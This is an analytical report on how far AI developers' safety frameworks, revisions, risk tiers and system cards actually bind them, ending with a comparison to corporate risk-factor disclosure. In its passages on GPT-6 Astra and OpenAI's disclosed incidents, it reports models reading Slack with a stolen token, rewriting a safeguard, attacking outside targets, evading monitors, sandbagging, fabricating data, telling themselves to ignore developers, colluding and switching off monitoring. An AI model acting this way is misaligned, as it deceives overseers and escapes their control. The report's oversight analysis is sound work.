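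Selection can also make developers look worse than they are. Staff may find a problem early, fix it and never mention it, and journalists have more reason to report a reckless launch than a month of careful testing. These omissions lower p in the formula, but they may not cancel out the omissions that make developers look better, because the developer controls most of the information. Amodei defended Anthropic's record by writing that it had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. To settle that disagreement, we would need to know when the company refused to make such sacrifices as well as when it made them.

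The cases of restraint also all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and most date from the second half of 2026. By then, Johnson reports, models from several developers had escaped from internal testing environments and in some cases broken into real systems. California's law had taken effect, and politicians of both parties were under pressure to act. Any of these developments could have made executives more cautious even without a risk review. They could also have made executives take reviews more seriously, in which case a review's influence would depend on the circumstances at the time.

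Even with these gaps, the record shows that reviews sometimes change what developers do. Opus 4 got safeguards that Sonnet 4 did not, OpenAI extended its monitoring because of the finding about Astra, and Anthropic delayed launches because of weak filters. Accepting these burdens does not prove that companies use reviews to guide decisions, but it would be odd for them to accept them all if the findings did not matter. There is much less evidence of how often reviews have this effect, and there is no known case in which a published threshold permanently stopped a leading developer from releasing a model.

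| Case | What the review found | Did a published rule require action? | What the developer did | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out significant help with weapons | Yes, the ASL-3 threshold | Released it with stricter safeguards | Filters and security, but no announced delay |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical cyber ability | Yes, the Critical threshold | Paused some work, extended monitoring and released it with limits on cyber use | Several weeks of delay, extra computing and interrupted tasks |
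| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could find serious flaws in major software | No, discretion | Gave access to about fifty organisations | Lost public sales, partly offset by publicity |
| OpenAI's long-running model, July 2026 | Tests missed failures that staff later saw in use | None cited, discretion | Paused internal access | Temporary loss of internal use |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and overstepping of instructions | A general standard with no published pass mark, so largely discretion | Cancelled the October release | A missed launch and some unhappy users |
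| Anthropic's paused releases, announced November 2026 | Filters against misuse were too weak | None cited, discretion | Pushed back some launches | Delayed sales of unknown size |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Security and alignment fell short of a new internal standard | None cited, discretion | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Part of any lead over competitors |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores, but some testers were uneasy | No, discretion | Released it, then began withdrawing it three days later | Little cost to waiting, and public embarrassment for not doing so |
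| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, 2025 | Full findings were not public at launch | Voluntary promises of disputed scope, and no threshold known to require a delay | Released the models before or without a full report | Criticism, but no legal penalty |

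## How firm are the written commitments, and what happens when they are revised?

Nobody has identified a published threshold that permanently stopped a leading developer from releasing a model. This may be partly because many of the promises are vague and because developers can rewrite a promise before having to act on it.

### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 criteria include whether a company states how much risk it will accept and whether one executive is responsible for managing risk. The paper gives each company a percentage score on every criterion, with the quotations and reasoning behind it, and combines the scores using weights.

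Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by copying promises its competitors had already made.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
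| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on promises to look for unknown dangers. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. On the danger of losing control of a model, they mostly described research they hoped to do.

Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider", which leave the company free to decide later. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account. If so, a framework could influence a company's decisions even though outsiders couldn't check whether it had.

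The researchers scored what companies wrote, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. The scores also become outdated quickly. Anthropic replaced its policy less than three months after the study came out.

### Changes that developers don't point out

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. A commitment is any statement that the developer does or will do something, however weakly worded. A change is "material" if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result.

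Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment or its general subject without explaining how it changed. It is silent if the account mentions neither. The "silent revision rate" has a strict and a lenient form:

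strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025 and listed twelve changes. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI had announced 18, partly announced 14 and not mentioned 10. That means 57% were not fully announced, including the 24% that were not mentioned at all. One of the unmentioned changes was a footnote saying that most models adapted from one below the High threshold don't need additional safeguards. Another weakened a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing.

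Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. So for about a third of the 392 material changes, the developer mentioned the right subject but did not say what had changed. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. In the latest of these, it dropped its rule that a model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK.

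Developers can also change a framework without giving it a new version number. Meta did this in March 2025, when it replaced its file and deleted words that had made the framework cover models that only matched the most capable ones.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if each counts as a strengthening, that share falls to about 48% of all material changes. The balance varied between revisions. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update, for example, strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six.

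By the strict measure, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore almost as likely to mention the subject of a commitment when they weakened it as when they strengthened it, but they were less likely to say which way it had changed.

Zhu considered two explanations. One is that people who write changelogs may describe the main themes of a revision and overlook the details, but they would then omit strengthenings as often as weakenings. The other, decoupling, fits the pattern better, because an organisation concerned with appearances would advertise what it had added and say less about what it had loosened. Zhu did not conclude that anyone deliberately hid anything, since the staff who write changelogs may just be keen on the new measures.

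These rates are somewhat uncertain. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help code the changes and to check the coding, and no second person coded them independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, their coding largely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but matched it much less on how fully developers had announced them. Before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate was 53% and the strict rate was 67%, close to its final value. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the strict rate to 49%. Even so, people who rely on developers' summaries will miss many changes.

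California's requirement that developers publish their reasons for major changes has not obviously helped. The strict rate was 60% for three revisions made before the requirement took effect and 67% for five made afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. A developer can honestly explain why it revised a document without listing every change.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

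In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. It loosened this promise in 2024 by allowing interim measures that gave the same level of assurance when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The version in force until February 2026 still contained some firm promises. Anthropic would pause training a model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place, and as a last resort would delete a model it could not secure.

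Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

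- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

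Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, even though Anthropic was most worried about that situation. It is also a likely situation, since any developer's lead tends to be small.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available by the time longer laboratory studies ended. Governments had also done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected later models to need might be impossible for one company to build, and the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

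Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It admitted that this had not happened yet. It could have kept the promise and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. Rejecting that option counts in its favour, because openly withdrawing a promise misleads people less than keeping an empty one.

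The timing gives critics a strong argument. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It also said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. A promise to pause matters most when the developer has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation was getting closer.

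Zhu counted 86 material changes in the rewrite. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated existing commitments, 4 strengthened them and 26 were additions. Anthropic explained at length why it ended its unilateral promises, but did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its eight revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

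Anthropic replaced the old promises with risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of public goals that it does not treat as binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its bioweapon filters. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an external review of that section of the February report, found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. However, Anthropic does not have to stop anything if it misses a goal or receives a critical review.

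### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 was still current on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research and states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Clearer wording, but no new duty to pause |
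| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger oversight |
| 3.3, 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons | Closer to the threat Anthropic is worried about, by its own account |
| 3.4, 8 July | Redefines the research threshold again, requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions, and gives the full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Mixed |

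Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not used its new power to request an outside review of the August risk report.

Whether a model crosses the research threshold can depend heavily on how the threshold is defined. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In version 3.4, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

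If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady, then AI has doubled what the pace would have been. Under version 3.4, this doubling does not count toward the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect progress that reinforces itself and keeps accelerating. That is sensible, but it also rules out one way the company might have crossed the threshold sooner.

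The new definition did not protect Anthropic for long. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

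Anthropic could have redefined the threshold again if it had wanted only to avoid crossing it, but crossing it had also become less of a burden because it no longer triggers an automatic pause. Crossing it can require an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, and it makes the two promises about competitors apply. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models that month, as Eadicicco reported. Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, a judgement the policy leaves to the company.

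### Competitors and missing numbers

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may also lower its requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a High or Critical model of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admit that it is lowering its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI listed this clause among its changes, so Zhu counted it as an announced weakening.

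The clause makes some sense. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, strict filters at OpenAI may prevent little harm and mainly inconvenience honest users. But Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose three companies block 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests. The two stricter companies could both drop to 65% and still have better safeguards than the third. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in September 2025, which lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

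In the same revision, DeepMind made one of its thresholds vaguer, although it announced that it had "sharpened" them. The threshold had covered models that substantially speed up AI progress, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number.

The number may have been only an example, and Zhu's rules usually treat a change to an example as immaterial, but DeepMind also removed the dates that had given readers a fixed period for comparison. Another change in the same sentence may matter more. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" in this way. Read literally, the new wording means that a model able to speed up AI development does not cross the threshold until someone uses it to do so.

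### When is a revision an escape?

When a company revises a written commitment, the timing is the main clue to whether it is fixing a bad rule or avoiding a good one.

In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. The company had little to gain from excusing a three-day delay, though changing a rule after breaking it looks bad. Its explanation was also plausible. It said the short deadline had led staff to run tests often instead of improving them.

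A change in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires protection against people who might steal a model. On 14 May, the company made the standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against its own most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

Anthropic explained that it expected the danger from biological weapons to come mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and thought the few employees capable of stealing the model added little to the risk. It also published a marked-up copy, so outsiders could see the edit and dispute the argument. Staff may have been honestly correcting a flaw they noticed only when they had to apply the standard to a real model. People often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first try to follow it, so honest corrections and attempts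 to avoid the rule tend to come at the same time.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy probably reflected both learning and a retreat from a demanding commitment. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were ambiguous, but it could have defined them better without withdrawing its promise to pause. It withdrew the promise because it expected the burden to become too great if it was the only developer keeping it. By its own account, Anthropic had met the ASL-3 standard without excessive burden, and the policy had pushed it to build better filters. The written rules therefore seem to have changed what Anthropic did while they were manageable, and the company removed the most demanding ones before they could be tested.

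Developers could make their revisions easier to trust by applying the old rule to any model already in training and the new one only to later models. If the old rule was a mistake, the company would have to follow it for several more months. But this approach would remove the main reason for suspicion, because no company could loosen a rule to let its next model through.

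## Do the published reports show that developers kept their promises?

A developer can break a promise without revising it, and outsiders usually have only the developer's own reports to check whether it did. In May 2026, OpenAI published a promise in its framework that was specific enough to check against its reports on three later model releases.

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's statutory framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It describes three risk tiers, with tier three the most dangerous.

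In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (14 September 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had given no tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. These omissions could be illegal because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

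OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its voluntary Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the statutory framework explains how the same practices meet particular regulations. This answer is convincing for cyberattacks, because OpenAI defines Tier 3 in almost the same words as the Critical level, which it had publicly assigned to Astra. But it is weak for loss of control, because according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that danger.

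| Danger | What the statutory framework contains | What the public learned about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | No tier, but a Critical rating that matches Tier 3 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Three tiers | No tier, though the Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons under other labels |
| Harmful manipulation | No defined tiers | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls mostly exploratory | No tier, but many test results on disobedience, deception and evading monitors |

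The framework's wording gives OpenAI a better defence than its public reply did. OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and to publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, so no model could have received a tier for that risk. It may also have put Astra's tiers in the report it prepares for regulators, which the public cannot see.

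Other passages support the Midas Project's case. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each danger before deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of such assessments and their results. Even if the tier is optional, the public should be able to find OpenAI's conclusion about how much loss-of-control risk Astra poses. OpenAI could argue that the card's long sections on alignment and monitoring provide that conclusion, but Forlini found no section that matched the category.

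A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations where testers push it to. A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its written reasoning. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that the model could, when testers told it to, deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and that it could sometimes evade monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI published much of the evidence but not its judgement of whether "sometimes" is close enough to "reliably".

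A published tier might still have changed little, because the framework does not list the safeguards that each tier requires. OpenAI promises only to choose suitable safeguards and not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

OpenAI has edited Astra's card since the accusation, so it could have added the tiers. The change log lists four edits between 22 and 29 September, none of which mentions risk tiers.

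An earlier dispute also arose from loose wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cyberattacks, and the Midas Project accused the company of ignoring its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but called its own wording "ambiguous". In the report it published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but because it gave this clarification while releasing a model that depended on it, the clarification is hard to distinguish from an excuse.

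### What California has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has since sued OpenAI, but mainly over its conduct during testing. His office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law.

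Bonta filed the suit on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisances. The complaint's introduction does not mention the missing tiers.

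The suit does accuse OpenAI of breaking promises in a broader sense. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

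OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified. Pusateri said that since the incident, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta's choice of laws suggests that general assurances about safety may put a developer at greater legal risk than a missed entry in its framework. Under SB 53, the penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million. In the November suit, the state is seeking OpenAI's profits and changes to how it develops its models.

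### What system cards contain

A system card's length is a poor guide to whether it answers the questions its developer promised to answer. Astra's card runs to nearly 250,000 characters with its later appendices, about as long as a short novel. OpenAI could have added the missing tiers in a few lines.

The card does well at disclosing failures. OpenAI describes a simulated task in which a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret token inside a running service and used it to read Slack messages without authorisation. In another task, a safeguard stopped engineers from launching unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote it so that it could launch some. OpenAI also discloses that Astra triggered fewer warnings overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials.

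There is much less evidence that these results affected the release decision. OpenAI reported that its ability to monitor Astra's reasoning had fallen substantially, but wrote that it was still confident in releasing the model because, in its tests, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It did not say how much worse the monitoring results would have had to be to delay the launch.

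Anthropic explained its 2025 decision about Claude Opus 4 more clearly. Readers could follow and dispute each step from the test results to the stricter safeguards.

Other developers have given readers less information or published it late. The model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out weeks after the models. Meta published a card with Llama 4 in April 2025. In it, Meta concluded that the models would not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but did not give the scores behind that conclusion.

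xAI did make one promise that was very easy to check, the 50% limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test that it later dropped. Its Grok 4 card reported a rate of 43%. xAI kept its promise, but a model that is dishonest in 43% of such tests is hardly reassuring. A report can therefore show perfect compliance with a rule that was too weak to matter.

### Do the tests support the conclusions?

OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol rests partly on a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI took real tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, cut off each conversation at a certain point and had each model continue from there. Another AI system imitated the software tools' responses. OpenAI then used an automated monitor to look for misconduct, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system.

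The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for Sol. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

One reason to be careful with the result is that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A model may behave better than it normally would when it detects a test. OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a possible test and still found about 57% fewer serious cases. This check misses tasks in which a model detected the test but did not write that down.

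The monitor itself is a bigger problem, because it relied on the models' written reasoning, where Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information. Some of the fall in flagged cases could therefore come from misconduct that the monitor missed. Ignoring false alarms,

true number of serious cases = flagged cases ÷ share of cases the monitor catches

If the monitor catches 80% of Sol's serious cases, the true number for Sol is about 91. Astra would have just as many if the monitor caught only 37% of its cases. The detection rate seems unlikely to drop that far for conspicuous acts such as deleting files, which OpenAI says a monitor can often recognise from the actions alone. Such a drop is more plausible for quiet deception, such as deliberately poor work that looks like an honest mistake. The simulation is therefore good evidence that Astra commits fewer obvious violations, but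 weaker evidence about hidden ones.

### What outside reviewers saw

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw Astra's unauthorised attacks during difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. The model had already failed several times, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not harm anyone.

Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, including some it had recognised as automated. Astra often considered whether the environment was fake, and AISI cautioned that it could not tell how much this affected the model's behaviour. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra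 sabotaging safety research on its own initiative.

Astra had made no such attacks in OpenAI's own test based on the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI warned that this was limited evidence because the test used only two planted targets. Two honest testers can get different results, so it matters who designs the test.

OpenAI summarised AISI's findings in Astra's card. The change log does not list the summary as a later addition, so OpenAI probably knew the results when it released the model. It did not name any change it made in response. In the card's overview, OpenAI left out the findings and wrote that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised tasks. That claim and AISI's findings can both be true, but anyone who read only the overview would have missed the most worrying outside result.

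Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had access to a nearly final version of Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It never did so in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim or failed to correct one.

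Apollo did not consider these figures substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, although they look like a large improvement. It had little time, and 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, included statements showing awareness of being tested. Apollo could not make the same comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing Apollo's doubts about evidence that favoured its own model, but it also controlled the access that limited what Apollo could conclude.

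METR disagreed more directly with a developer when it reviewed the conclusions about automated AI research in Anthropic's risk reports. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. METR's reviews may have contributed to that declaration, but Anthropic gave other reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the reviews made.

In each case, the reviewers gave the public information that the developer's own tests had not provided. There is less evidence that they changed a release. AISI and Apollo supplied findings and caveats, but OpenAI still made the decision about release.

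### What the indexes measure

Two indexes compare developers more systematically. One, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Within months, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out a risk assessment it had promised. Both judgements could be right, because a company may do more testing than its competitors and still not report what its own framework requires.

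The other is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. That edition used some new questions and assessed some new companies, so the fall does not mean every company became more secretive.

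These indexes are useful for comparing how much companies disclose, but neither replaces checking each promise. For example, a company could raise its transparency score by publishing more about its training data while still saying nothing about loss of control.

### Failures that developers report themselves

Developers have sometimes admitted breaking their own rules or leaving out safeguards. Anthropic, for example, admitted that in 2024 it ran tests after they were due, and that bioweapon filters were missing for its contractors. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either lapse.

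On 16 September 2026, two days after the Midas Project's accusation became public, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found these in 27 of the summaries the model used to keep track of its work.
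- GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes during training and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up company earnings when it could not find the real figures.
- Models twice uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises exchanged answers by using an internal software store as a message board.
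- Agents working together put a spreadsheet on public websites, despite instructions to use only local files.

The earliest incident happened in October 2025, and the public learned of it about eleven months later. OpenAI blamed weak security controls and models that had improved faster than it expected.

SB 53 would not have filled this gap. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not even require OpenAI to report the much more serious attack on Hugging Face. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers SB 53's narrower scope a mistake.

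OpenAI therefore set its own deadlines. It promises to publish simple incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex incidents, especially those involving other companies, can take longer, and legal or security duties can delay the details. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. An employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

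Unlike a system card, the new process gives staff a way to challenge a decision to stay silent. But OpenAI still decides which cases are simple, and outsiders cannot check whether it met a deadline unless they know when the period began.

In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Boone. A month earlier, it had presented its monitoring of all of Astra's tool use as one of the model's main safeguards. The October disclosure shows that a safeguard can be in place, as promised, and still not work, though it does not establish that Astra's monitoring failed.

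The state's complaint suggests how incomplete the public record may be. Bonta says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if all six September incidents were among them, they would make up less than 8% of the total. However, OpenAI has published accounts of other incidents, and the two sides may count incidents differently. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a regulator with legal powers could not find out how much the published reports had left out.

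## What has risk disclosure to investors taught about boilerplate?

AI developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023, but American public companies have described their risks to investors for decades. Critics suspect both groups of writing for lawyers rather than readers. Researchers have far more evidence to test this suspicion for public companies than for AI developers, because thousands of public companies publish risk warnings every year, and investors, judges and regulators respond to them.

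### The rules

Companies have long had to list "risk factors" when they offer shares or bonds for sale. In 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, extended this duty to annual reports. Companies do not have to estimate how likely each risk is or how much it would cost them (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013, *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*).

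The SEC asks companies for concise warnings about their particular risks and tells them to avoid boilerplate, standard wording that would fit almost any company. Companies often use boilerplate anyway. In 2009, for example, the gun maker Remington Arms gave investors warnings that almost any manufacturer could have given. It said that its business depended on economic factors beyond its control and that acts of God might destroy the goods in its warehouses.

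An older law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, gives companies a reason to write this way. It created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts. If investors sue over a forecast that turned out wrong, the company is protected if it published the forecast with "meaningful cautionary" language about important factors that could change the result. Congress wrote in an accompanying report that boilerplate would not be enough, but did not define "meaningful". A company without such warnings can still win if the investors cannot prove that it knew the forecast was false, but good enough warnings usually let it win without the judge asking what its executives believed.

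In *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out that the risk factors in an annual report may count as this cautionary language. A rule meant to inform investors therefore also gave companies legal protection.

The 1995 safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public. Companies making these offerings rely instead on an older judge-made rule, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Under this rule, a forecast surrounded by specific warnings is not misleading, because a reasonable investor would read the forecast and warnings together. A leading 1993 case concerned bonds that funded one of Donald Trump's casinos.

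The doctrine matters because investors in a public offering can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They only need to show a false statement or an important omission in the registration statement, which the company files before selling shares. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot. A company going public therefore has an even stronger reason to mention everything that might go wrong.

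### Why long lists pay

Suppose an established company forecasts 20% growth, sales disappoint and its shares fall. The legal rules then work roughly like this:

1. Shareholders sue, arguing that the forecast misled them.
2. The company asks the judge to dismiss the case before the shareholders' lawyers can demand its internal documents.
3. The judge compares what went wrong with what the company had warned about.
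4. If the warnings covered the problem, the claim about the forecast usually ends there. If they did not, the case may continue, and the company may pay a large settlement.
5. Lawyers at other companies read the ruling and copy any warning that worked.

A missing warning can lose a case, but an unnecessary one almost never does. A company that thinks only about lawsuits should add a warning whenever

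p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the risk occurs and leads to a lawsuit, r is how much the warning reduces the chance of losing, L is the cost of losing and c is the cost of adding the warning. As an invented example, take a risk with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a lawsuit that would cost $50 million to lose. If a warning reduces the chance of losing by 10 percentage points, it is worth $5,000, and a lawyer can copy a paragraph from a competitor for much less. The same calculation justifies hundreds of other remote warnings. It leaves out the time that readers waste looking for the important ones, because the company does not pay for that.

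Vague wording helps for a similar reason. "We may lose important suppliers" covers many more misfortunes than "an earthquake may close our chip supplier's factory in Taiwan".

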